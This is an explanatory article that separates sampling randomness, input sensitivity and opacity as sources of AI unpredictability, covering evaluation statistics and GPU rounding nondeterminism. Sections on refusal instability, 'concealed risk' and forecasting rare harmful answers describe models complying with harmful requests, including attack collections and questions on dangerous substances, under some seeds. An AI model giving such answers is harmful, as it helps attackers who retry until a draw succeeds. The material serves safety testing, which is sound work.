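# Randomness, Sensitivity and Opacity as Separate Sources of AI Unpredictability

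## What randomness, sensitivity and opacity are

Unpredictability in artificial intelligence (AI) is the difficulty of saying in advance what an AI system will do. A chatbot may give two different answers to the same question, a slight rewording may reverse its answer, and a system that passed every test may do something its developers did not foresee. These problems can have three separate sources, though arguments about AI risk often treat them as one problem.

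Sampling randomness is variation that arises because the program chooses each piece of its text pseudo-randomly. Sensitivity means that a small change in the input or running conditions produces a large change in the output. Opacity means that people don't understand the mechanism well enough to predict what the system will do without running it. The remedies differ. Repeating the same random choices makes an answer repeatable but no easier to explain, while a complete explanation of the mechanism would leave the sampling just as random.

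### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program built around a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are fixed by training. It handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of usually tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) stress that nothing random has happened up to this point. The same tokens, weights and numerical conditions give the same logits.

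A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. For token i with logit zᵢ,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every number positive, and the division makes them add up to one. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how far the program favours high scores. Only the gaps between logits matter, because the ratio of two probabilities is exp((zᵢ − zⱼ) / T). Halving the temperature therefore has the same effect as doubling every gap.

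Raschka (2026) uses the unfinished sentence "The weather today is cold and" in slides on text watermarking. As an illustration, we assume it has only three possible continuations and invent their scores.

| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 | always chosen |
| grey | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 | never chosen |
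| windy | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 | never chosen |

The formula doesn't work at temperature zero because it divides by the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal explain that software usually treats zero as a special case and takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. If two tokens tie exactly, a fixed rule such as "lowest number in the vocabulary" decides between them, so greedy decoding involves no random draw.

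At any higher temperature, the program draws the token. It lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, gets a number u between 0 and 1 from a pseudo-random generator, and picks the token whose stretch contains u. At temperature 1, "overcast" covers the line from 0 to 0.665 and "grey" covers it from 0.665 to 0.910, so a draw of 0.70 gives "grey". At temperature 0.5, "overcast" covers the line from 0 to 0.867, so the same draw gives "overcast".

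The generator is a deterministic algorithm whose starting number, the seed, fixes every draw. In Raschka's illustration, seed 42 always leads to "overcast" and seed 99 always to "grey". Each draw moves the generator on, so sending the same prompt again does not guarantee the same answer. Hydari and Iqbal show this with a script that samples ten tokens from one unchanged prompt at a deliberately high temperature. The tokens often differ, but resetting the generator to its original seed brings back the same ten.

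After the program selects a token, it adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text, so one different token changes the input to every later step. From any point, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different twenty-token continuations.

Sampled text can still be exactly repeatable. Hydari and Iqbal load two separate copies of GPT-2, a small and old language model, give both the same prompt and seed, and let each sample 40 tokens at temperature 0.8. The two outputs match token for token, which can be explained by induction. At each step, equal texts give equal logits and equal generator states give equal random draws, so both copies select the same token and their texts are still equal at the next step. The demonstration runs on an ordinary processor with one request at a time, which is about the easiest setting for repeatability, and Hydari and Iqbal warn against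 generalising from it to commercial services.

### One formula for all three

A single expression can hold everything that decides an answer:

y = F(x, e, s)

Here y is the output and x is the visible input, meaning the text that a user or tester can see and record. The execution conditions, e, are the hardware, number format, software version and other requests that the machine handles at the same moment. The seed is s, and F is the system itself, including its weights and decoding settings such as temperature. If a provider replaces the model without announcing it, F changes. Text that a service adds out of the user's sight, such as a retrieved document, is part of e until someone records it and includes it in x.

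Sampling randomness is the variation in output when x and e stay fixed and the seed s varies. Each possible output has a definite probability. Someone who understood F perfectly could state those probabilities but could not predict the next output without knowing the seed.

Sensitivity is a property of F. The system is sensitive if, with s fixed, a small change in x or e makes a large difference to y. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe in which, after "sugar, flour, and", the token "eggs" has probability 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A rounding difference in the arithmetic can swap their ranking, so that greedy decoding picks "butter" and the rest of the recipe follows from it.

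A fixed seed does not protect against this. In the weather example, the boundary between "overcast" and "grey" lies at about 0.6652. If the seed produces a draw of 0.6650, a disturbance that moves the boundary down to 0.6649 changes the output from one word to the other, even though the draw is the same. Chaos is stricter than sensitivity. It requires small differences in a bounded deterministic system to grow exponentially on average, and one flipped near-tie is not nearly enough to show that.

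Opacity means that people can find out what F does with a new input only by running it. Randomness and sensitivity are properties of the system alone, but opacity also depends on who is trying to predict the system and what that person knows. A bank's credit program may be opaque to an applicant and clear to its programmer. The developers of a large language model are often not much better able to predict it than its users are, because someone with the weights can run F, copy it and inspect every number in it without being able to say what it will do.

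### Why an unrecorded condition looks like chance

Users see x and y. They hardly ever see e, and so any change in e reaches them as variation without a cause.

The clearest case comes from servers that process many people's requests together in batches. The number of requests in a batch can change how the machine rounds its arithmetic, and so slightly change the logits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero, with no random draw, produced 80 different answers. After the engineers made each result independent of the batch, a property called batch invariance, all 1,000 answers were identical. The original server was deterministic in the sense that the same full set of requests would always have given the same results. But a user who cannot see the other requests cannot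 distinguish this variation from randomness.

Joshi and colleagues observe that whether such a server is deterministic depends on whether "the same input" includes the hardware, the software version and other users' traffic. They side with the user, who expects identical outputs for identical prompts. Treating those conditions as a separate variable, e, makes the dispute unnecessary. The server is deterministic given x, e and s together, but its output can vary when only x is fixed.

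Some changes in e are slower and do more damage. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of degraded and inconsistent answers. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), this at first looked like normal variation in performance but came from three separate infrastructure faults. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the matter as resolved on 17 September. Users who blamed a bad answer on chance in those weeks may well have been wrong, and asking the same question twice more would not have revealed the mistake.

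The opposite mistake is also possible, because a draw that looks random can depend on something hidden. Some providers mark their text with a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers cannot see. In the method Raschka describes for Claude, a secret key and the preceding tokens together set the seed for the next draw. To a reader, the choice of "grey" over "overcast" looks like ordinary sampling, but someone with the key can detect a pattern across many such choices. When someone calls a hosted model's output random, it has usually varied with something they did not record. That something may be s, but the variation alone does not prove it.

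### Systems that have one source without the others

Simple systems show that none of the three implies another.

| System | Sampling randomness | Sensitivity | Opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair die, treated as a pure draw | Yes | No; there is no input to disturb | No; the odds are one in six for each face |
| A double pendulum (one pendulum hung from the end of another), swinging widely | No | Yes; a tiny difference at the start soon gives a different motion | No; the equations of motion are well known |
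| A pricing program with a smooth but undisclosed formula | No | No; a slightly larger order costs slightly more | Yes, for anyone who has not seen the formula |
| A cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length | No | Yes; one altered character scrambles the whole string | Yes, in that nobody can tell the string without computing it, although every step is public |
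| A hosted chatbot | Possible, and usual when sampling is on | Possible | Possible, and usual for large models |

The die, the pendulum and the pricing program each have exactly one of the three properties, which shows that the properties are independent. The pricing program is opaque, even though it gives the same price for the same order every time and small changes to an order have little effect on the price. A customer who has only ever bought ten units cannot know what it will charge for ten thousand. Repeating the usual order or varying it slightly would not reveal a surprising price at that size.

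Publishing the pricing formula would end the pricing program's opacity. The hash function is already entirely public, but the only way to learn its output is still to carry out the steps, because its designers intended there to be no shortcut. Publishing a mechanism therefore does not necessarily make its output predictable. The same applies when a developer releases a model's weights and describes the model as transparent.

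A real die obeys the laws of mechanics, and small differences in the throw can change which face lands up. Described that way, it is more like the pendulum than a lottery. It counts as random in the table only because the description there leaves out the throw, much as a user's description of a chatbot leaves out the server's other traffic.

### Where variation enters an agent

An agent is an AI system that uses a language model to take actions, for instance to search the web, query a database or edit code, and that feeds the results back to the model. Its runs can diverge in more places than a chatbot's can. Hydari and Iqbal sort this variation by the layer at which it enters. Their typology has six layers:

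- token sampling
- the model's computation and the servers that run it
- the construction of the text the model receives, including retrieved documents and memory
- the software that turns the model's output into an action, with its retries and safety checks
- the responses of tools and of the outside world
- the consequences in a business process

A tester can control or replay different things at each layer. A seed controls the sampling, but it cannot keep a web page from changing or a database from timing out, so the tester has to record the tools' outputs and replay them.

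Much of this fits the formula. Token sampling is s, and model serving is e. The constructed text is the difference between what the user typed and what the model received. To cover tools and parsing, one can apply F to each model call in turn, or let F stand for the whole agent and include the state of the outside world in e. The business layer is different because a changed refund decision is a consequence of variation, which Hydari and Iqbal themselves distinguish from its sources and manifestations.

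In the typology, sensitivity appears as the amplification that carries a difference from one layer to the next, rather than as a layer of its own. In the tutorial's running example of a customer-support agent, a few tokens determine whether the agent looks up an order or escalates the case to a human, and everything afterwards depends on that choice. Similarly, a data agent may query a database for customers whose status is "active", or for those whose status is "active" or "pending". The two queries look almost the same but can return very different lists.

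The typology leaves out opacity because its purpose is to sort differences between runs, and a system that repeats itself exactly has none. Suppose an engineer froze every layer of the support agent by fixing the seed and servers and using recorded documents and tool responses. The agent would always make the same refund decision on the same complaint, but its owner might still have no idea what it would do with a new kind of complaint. The typology is a good guide to where two runs diverged, but even a complete log of such differences is not evidence that anyone understands the agent.

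### The order of tests

A tester can identify which source is at work by holding the parts of y = F(x, e, s) fixed one after another. The order matters because the effect of an uncontrolled seed can be mistaken for sensitivity, and either of them can make a well-understood system look opaque.

The first test is to repeat the same prompt with a fixed seed. If answers that used to differ are now identical, the difference came from sampling. If they still differ, either the execution conditions are changing between runs or the seed did not take effect. Setting the temperature to zero is a common substitute, but it removes the random draws instead of repeating them, so the result describes a somewhat different system from the one people use.

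This test has always been weak on hosted models and is unavailable on several recent ones. In its documentation of the seed parameter, OpenAI promised only to do its best to make sampling repeatable, and it supplied a "system fingerprint" so that developers could notice changes in its servers. Microsoft offers the same feature and warns that some variation is not uncommon even when the seed and fingerprint both match, and that longer answers generally repeat less well. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user of OpenAI's developer forum complained that the company had deprecated the seed in its older interface and offered none in the newer one.

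OpenAI and Anthropic are also withdrawing control over temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless they have switched off the model's reasoning, which they cannot do with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* state that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 return an error when a request sets a non-default temperature. Outside testers can measure how much such a model's answers vary, but they cannot switch off sampling to see how much variation remains.

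The next step is to fix the execution conditions, e, by keeping the same hardware and software version and using either identical batches or software whose outputs don't depend on the batch. This generally requires having the weights and running the model on one's own machine. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that removes the effect of the batch in SGLang, a program for running language models. If variation that remained under a fixed seed now stops, its source was sensitivity to e. If it continues, something unrecorded is still changing, and the tester should look for it before going further. Once the outputs repeat, it is worth letting the seed vary again to measure sampling randomness, which is then the only source of variation.

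To test for sensitivity to x, a tester can keep the seed and conditions under control and change the input slightly, by rewording the prompt, reordering its parts or adding a typing error. Large changes in the answer show sensitivity. Joshi and colleagues found that models which seemed perfectly reliable on the standard wording of an instruction failed with substantial probability on paraphrases, reorderings and noisy versions. If sampling is on, the tester should compare rates over many seeds, because rewording a prompt shifts all the probabilities a little, and a single draw may land on a different token even when the shift is small.

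The tester also has to define "slightly". Inserting the word "not" changes the text only slightly but should reverse the answer. According to OpenAI's guide, GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to information in its context, so an unclear instruction in an accompanying file may make it stop work early. Whether that is excessive sensitivity or obedience depends on the instruction.

In the last step, someone who has an account of how the system works uses it to write down what the system will do with new inputs, before anyone runs them. If the system samples its outputs, the predictions should be rates, as they would be for a die. The new inputs have to differ from the old ones in ways that matter, because a person can predict familiar cases from memory without understanding the system. Correct predictions on unfamiliar cases show that the system is not opaque to that person, at least over the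 range of the test. If the predictions fail even though the seed and conditions are fixed and small changes of wording have little effect, neither randomness nor sensitivity explains the failure, and the account is wrong or incomplete.

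## Measuring how much the answers vary from sampling

Repeating a prompt with a fixed seed shows whether sampling makes the answers differ. To measure how much they differ, a tester has to let the seed vary. The tester decides which rate matters, draws several answers to each of many questions at the temperature real users get, and reports the rate with its error.

### Choosing a rate

One model may always solve the same half of a test's problems and never the rest, while another has an even chance on every problem. Both average 50%, but repeated attempts distinguish them. If q is the chance that one answer to a problem is right, the chance that at least one of k independent answers is right is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, and the chance that all k are right is qᵏ. Researchers average these over the problems and call the results pass@k and pass^k, respectively. With five attempts, the first model scores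 50% on both measures, while the second scores 97% on pass@5 and 3% on pass^5.

Pass@k suits a programmer who can test each attempt and discard the bad ones, while pass^k suits a company whose support agent must handle the same complaint correctly every day. If q is instead the chance of a harmful answer, the first formula gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within k tries. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) recommends that developers of agents report pass@k and pass^k along with the single-attempt rate. In its tests of the coding model DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1.0, the single-attempt rate was 34.4%, but at least one of five attempts succeeded on 52.9% of tasks and all five succeeded on only 15.5%.

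### The standard error of a rate

The derivation here follows Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that the testers could have asked. Scores then vary because some questions are harder than others and because the model may answer the same question differently each time.

Let qᵢ be the chance that the model answers question i correctly, and let B be the variance of qᵢ between questions. A single answer scores 1 or 0, so its variance around qᵢ is qᵢ(1 − qᵢ). Let W, the variation within a question, be the average of that quantity. Averaging K independent answers to each question divides W by K. It leaves B alone, because asking a hard question again does not make it easier. Averaging over N independent questions divides both parts by N, which gives

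SE = √[(B + W/K) / N]

A tester can get the standard error without estimating B and W separately, by averaging the K scores for each question, computing the variance of those N averages, dividing by N and taking the square root. The rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95% confidence interval. A common mistake is to treat all N × K answers as independent, which makes the standard error look too small because answers to the same question share that question's difficulty.

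The same thing happens when questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

If a model answers in a single token, a tester with access to the token probabilities can read qᵢ directly, which eliminates W without repeated draws. This does not work if the model reasons in text before it answers.

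### When more draws stop helping

In Miller's worked example, the questions range evenly from impossible (q = 0) to certain (q = 1). Integrating over q gives B = 1/12 and W = 1/6. The table applies these values to tests of different sizes.

| Questions | Draws per question | Total answers | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.24 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 1.83 |
| 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 1.58 |
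| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 1.41 |
| 500 | 100 | 50,000 | 1.30 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.71 |

With 500 questions, going from ten draws per question to a hundred requires 45,000 more answers and reduces the error by about a tenth of a point. No number of draws can bring it below 1.29 points. Once W/K is small compared with B, more draws barely reduce the error, and the tester needs more questions instead. For a fixed total number of answers, the error is always smallest when every answer is to a different question. Testers still repeat questions because good questions are scarce, or because they want to measure W itself.

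Evaluators may care only about these particular questions, as with a list of 200 known complaints that a support agent must handle. B then drops out of the standard error, which becomes √[W / (N × K)], so more draws always reduce it.

Published advice on how many runs to make depends on which of these aims the tester has. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a one-point improvement about 36, at the conventional 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Their calculation assumes that scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in their data, and it holds the 500 tasks fixed. Thirty-six runs can therefore show that one agent beats another on those tasks, but not that it would do so on new ones.

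Miller's formula for comparing two models includes the variation between questions. In one example with 198 questions, raising the draws per question from 1 to 10 reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited draws would reduce it only to 6.6. Giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one helps more, because much of the variation in difficulty then cancels out.

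*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes that testers of agents also report the intraclass correlation, B / (B + W), which is the share of the total variance that lies between questions. It is 1 if repeated attempts at a question always get the same score, and one third in the evenly spread example.

### How far single runs mislead

Bjarnason and colleagues say that most papers on agents report a score from one run per task. To find out what is missed this way, they ran three open-weight models, each in two scaffolds, the programs that carry out a model's commands and return the results. The tasks were to fix the 500 software bugs in the SWE-Bench-Verified benchmark. They ran each combination of model and scaffold ten times at the temperature the model's developers suggest (0.6 for Qwen3-32B, 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.2 for Devstral-2) and ten times at temperature zero,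 for 60,000 attempts in all.

The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B at temperature 0.6, in the R2E-Gym scaffold, averaged 23.9%, with single runs scoring from 21.4% to 26.4%. Developers often announce improvements of around two points, but with this agent's standard deviation of 1.4 points, two runs would differ by two points or more roughly three times in ten without any change to the agent.

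These figures also allow a rough split of the variance. A standard deviation of 1.4 points over 500 tasks implies that W is about 500 × 0.014², or 0.098. The total variance of a right-or-wrong score that averages 23.9% is 0.239 × 0.761, or 0.182, which leaves about 0.084 for B. One run has a standard error of 1.9 points as an estimate of how the agent would do on similar new tasks, and the average of ten runs still has a standard error of 1.4 points. W includes the effects of varying execution conditions as well as sampling randomness.

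Whether a model refuses a harmful request can also vary from sample to sample. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of the temperatures 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. A separate language model labelled each of the 70,080 answers as refusal, partial help or compliance. At temperature 1.0, changing only the seed changed the label for 12.6% of requests to Gemma 3 12B and 23.6% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, with the two Qwen models in between. At temperature 0, the range was 4.9% to 12.0%. The paper's headline range of 18–28% is higher because it pools all four temperatures and so includes changes caused by temperature.

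Some of these flips came from the judge, which ran at temperature 1.0 and sometimes gave identical text different labels. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B had 81 requests with a flip, and for 9 of them its five answers were identical. Larsen treats nine as a minimum, since the judge may also have labeled trivially different answers inconsistently. A tester who wants to measure the model's variation also has to measure the judge's, for example by submitting the same answer several times.

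A flip rate also depends on how many answers the tester samples. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time and otherwise refuses, a set of five answers will contain a flip 23% of the time, and a set of twenty will contain one 64% of the time. The compliance rate for each request is better to report because it does not grow with the number of answers sampled.

In Larsen's results, the stability of the answers varied too much by topic for one average to describe it. For 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, fewer than 16 of 20 answers had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was that unstable. One run might therefore be adequate for self-harm requests but close to useless for copyright requests.

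### Failures too rare to see in testing

Suppose a tester runs a system 3,000 times and sees no failure. The estimated failure rate is zero, and so is the standard error from the formula, which is absurdly confident. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be before such a clean result became surprising. If each independent run fails with probability p, the chance of no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

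p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is just under 0.1%. A service used a million times a day could pass that test and still fail nearly a thousand times a day.

A failure that happens on average once in a million uses has a 0.3% chance of appearing in 3,000 test runs, but its chance of appearing at least once in a million uses is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

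Estimating how often a model fails across prompts also requires many independently chosen prompts. A hundred draws on each of 30 prompts make 3,000 answers but cover only 30 prompts. If the model fails on one prompt in a hundred, 30 randomly chosen prompts will include none of the failing prompts 74% of the time, however many answers the tester draws.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose that a bank's platform for building agents should carry a guarantee that no session exceeds a stated level of autonomy. A single counterexample would falsify this guarantee, so they base the assurance on how the platform's controls are built and use adversarial testing to look for a breach. This seems right, because no feasible number of clean runs could support such a guarantee.

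Testers can learn more from a limited number of prompts by measuring how likely each one is to produce a failure. A pass-or-fail test usually records the same result for a prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 draws as for one that never does. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. It then extrapolates from the highest probabilities in a small test to the highest probabilities expected in a large deployment.

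Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The method converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assumes that this score rises linearly with ln n among the riskiest prompts. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, gives some support for this assumption. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

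Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. Under the straight-line assumption, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the threshold is about 0.2% for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for one in 100,000. A developer who had never seen a failure would therefore expect some prompts to fail about once in 60 draws. If each of n prompts receives one answer, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where p₁ to pₙ are the prompts' elicitation probabilities.

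The main trial used questions about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues tested 100 to 1,000 prompts and used the results to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error was still large, at a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

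Most of these tests used the model's token probabilities to compute the chance of one specified harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller trial, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed 50% in three cases out of four. All the forecasts assume that prompts in deployment come from the same source as those in the test, an assumption that fails when an attacker adapts to the model. The method can warn a developer of trouble, but a low forecast is weak evidence of safety.

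### Why temperature zero is a poor cure

Miller advises against using greedy decoding, which makes no random draws, to get rid of sampling error unless the tester wants to study the model at temperature zero. In the evenly spread example, suppose the questions are true-or-false and the model answers each in one token. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above one half, and always gets it wrong if the chance was below. W falls from 1/6 to zero, but B rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single answer is still 1/4, and repeated draws can no longer reduce it.

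Temperature can also change the average score. If the model's chances of answering each question correctly range evenly from one third to one, its expected score is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature zero. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, by contrast, DeepSWE-preview did worse at temperature zero, solving 20.4% of tasks in the nano-agent scaffold compared with 31.4% at temperature 1.0. Devstral-2 barely changed in the same scaffold, scoring 63.5% at 0.2 and 63.8% at zero. A tester therefore cannot assume that the score at temperature zero is close to the score users will get. DeepSWE-preview's scores were also no steadier at temperature zero. Their standard deviation was 1.0 point at both temperatures, because changes in execution conditions still altered the runs.

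Greedy decoding is a problem for safety testing because it shows only one of the model's possible answers. If a model would comply with a dangerous request in 1% of sampled answers, its greedy answer may well be a refusal every time. Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical services because refusals are steadier there, but that advice is about running a service rather than testing it. If the service runs at temperature zero, the test should too.

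### Whether deterministic inference conceals risk

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi and colleagues extend this objection to deterministic inference in general. They argue that a language model is a probability distribution over answers, and that forcing it to give one answer per prompt hides both its abilities and its dangers. Their experiments mostly compare one greedy answer with several sampled at temperature 0.7.

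On reworded questions from four standard language tests, Claude kept 85–91% of its original accuracy when its final answer was chosen by a vote among ten sampled answers, compared with 79–82% with greedy decoding. DeepSeek-R1-Distill solved 67% of reasoning problems with greedy decoding, while at least one of 16 sampled answers was right for 82% of the problems. In the safety experiment, which used requests from collections of known attacks, an attack counted as successful if any of eight sampled answers was harmful.

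| Model | Harmful greedy answer | At least one harmful answer in eight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6% | 32% | 26 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 25 points |

Joshi and colleagues call the difference concealed risk because it consists of requests that a greedy test would pass as safe. They conclude that concealed risk makes up the largest share of total risk in the models that look safest under greedy decoding.

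There are reasons to doubt these numbers. The safety and reasoning results are simulations, according to their captions, so they illustrate the argument better than they measure the named models. The comparison also changes both the temperature and the number of attempts. Eight attempts give an attacker more chances than one at any temperature above zero, so a fair comparison would be between one greedy answer and one sampled answer. Larsen made a similar comparison and found the lowest average compliance, 3.0%, at temperature 1.0, though this may be because the answers were less coherent.

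The claim about safer-looking models is also weaker than it sounds. The concealed risk is almost the same for the last three models in the table. Its share of the total rises from 45% to 89% only because visible failures become rarer, while total risk falls by about half.

The basic point holds despite these criticisms because it follows from the probabilities. If the greedy answer is harmless but each sampled answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, 16 samples will include at least one harmful answer about 15% of the time, and greedy testing will never reveal this risk.

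But this is an argument against looking at a single greedy answer, which deterministic inference does not require. A tester can set the temperature to 0.7, fix the execution conditions and run seeds 1 to 1,000. The thousand answers will differ, and the tester can use them to estimate how often the model gives a harmful answer. If seed 417 produces something dangerous, running it again will reproduce the exact answer for study, and a second laboratory can check the whole count. The batch-invariant software from Thinking Machines Lab works at any temperature.

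Joshi and colleagues come close to accepting this. They recommend evaluations with fixed decoding settings, fixed seeds and a fixed number of samples, and they consider exact repetition essential for debugging software and for forensic analysis. But they object to treating one repeatable answer as a description of the model.

A tester who cannot set the seed can still publish all the answers along with the estimated rate. Others can then check the scoring and see whether new samples give a similar rate.

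## Finding out why answers differ at temperature zero

Temperature zero involves no random draw, so sampling cannot explain why two answers to the same prompt differ. The logits must have differed between runs. If neither the model nor the text it receives has changed, the usual cause is rounding, which depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. Suppose a machine keeps three significant decimal digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4, whose true sum is 1012. Working from left to right, it gets 1004, rounds this to 1000, and loses the other two fours in the same way, so the total is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, 1000 + 4 still rounds to 1000, but 4 + 4 gives 8, and 1000 + 8 gives 1008, which rounds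 to 1010.

Floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

Chips do this in binary, and three formats are common in AI. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, 23 of them for the digits after the leading digit. FP16 uses 16 bits, with 10 for those digits. BF16 also uses 16 bits but has only 7 for the digits, because it keeps as many exponent bits as FP32 to cover the same range of sizes. With m digit bits, neighbouring numbers between 2ᵏ and 2ᵏ⁺¹ are 2ᵏ⁻ᵐ apart, so a BF16 logit between 8 and 16 must be a multiple of 2³⁻⁷, or 0.0625.

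In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how batching affects a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They processed the same texts alone and in batches of 32, and counted what they call token flips, positions where the highest-scoring token changed.

| Format | Digit bits | Step between neighbouring numbers from 8 to 16 | Token flips in 32,640 positions |
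|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0625 | 320 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.0078 | 45 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.00000095 | 0 |

In each format, the smallest change they saw in the gap between the top two logits was exactly one such step. When they ran the texts alone a second time, nothing changed. FP32 prevented the flips in this test, but it takes about twice the memory and computation of the 16-bit formats, and most operators run their models in BF16.

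### The common explanation and its correction

Language models mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many cores that work at the same time. A popular explanation for the differing answers is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds their results as they arrive, so the rounding varies from run to run. Some GPU operations do work this way, using an atomic add, which includes every core's result in the total but doesn't fix the order. If language models depended on atomic adds, their rounding would depend on something close to physical chance.

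In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab showed that this explanation is mostly wrong. Its engineers multiplied the same two 2,048 by 2,048 matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got the same result each time, to the last bit. The forward pass, which computes logits from text, normally contains no atomic adds. Either one core adds a whole row, or several cores add fixed portions and the program combines their sums in a fixed order.

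The batch size varies. The engineers multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. Mathematically, the other rows don't affect that row's result, but the two results differed by as much as 1,669, in a sum whose individual terms ran up to a million. Each calculation gave exactly the same result when repeated. On a server, the load determines the batch size, which affects the order of addition and therefore the logits.

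In at least one case, identical batches have given different results, so a tester can't assume they will always match. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran one prompt repeatedly on an NVIDIA H100 chip, with nothing else in the batch, and got different texts from Qwen3-8B. At the 280th generated token, one logit moved from 24.625 to 24.5, a single BF16 step for numbers of that size, and the two leading tokens swapped places. The differences stopped when they switched off the attention routine from cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network operations. They did not establish what varied inside that routine, so the popular explanation could be right for this case.

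### How the batch changes a sum

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem using a kernel that adds rows of four numbers on two cores. If the batch has one row, the kernel splits the row so that both cores have work, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch has four rows, each core takes whole rows and computes a + b + c + d from left to right. With the numbers used earlier, the same request gets 1010 when it is alone and 1000 when it is in a batch of four.

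A batch-invariant kernel adds up each row in the same order regardless of batch size. Three operations in a language model need such kernels because they involve long sums.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token. The usual version, RMSNorm, divides each number by the square root of the mean of all the squares, and computing that mean requires a long sum. Each core can handle whole tokens in a large batch, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so engineers split each token's sum between several cores. The simplest fix is never to split the sum. Small batches then run more slowly than they could, but they finish quickly anyway.

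Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. Each number in the result is a sum of products, and the kernel usually divides the result into tiles and assigns each to one core. A 1,024 by 1,024 result makes only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to occupy all the cores of a large GPU. The kernel may then split each sum across several cores, a technique called split-K. Small batches may also use a different hardware instruction, which adds its inputs in another order.

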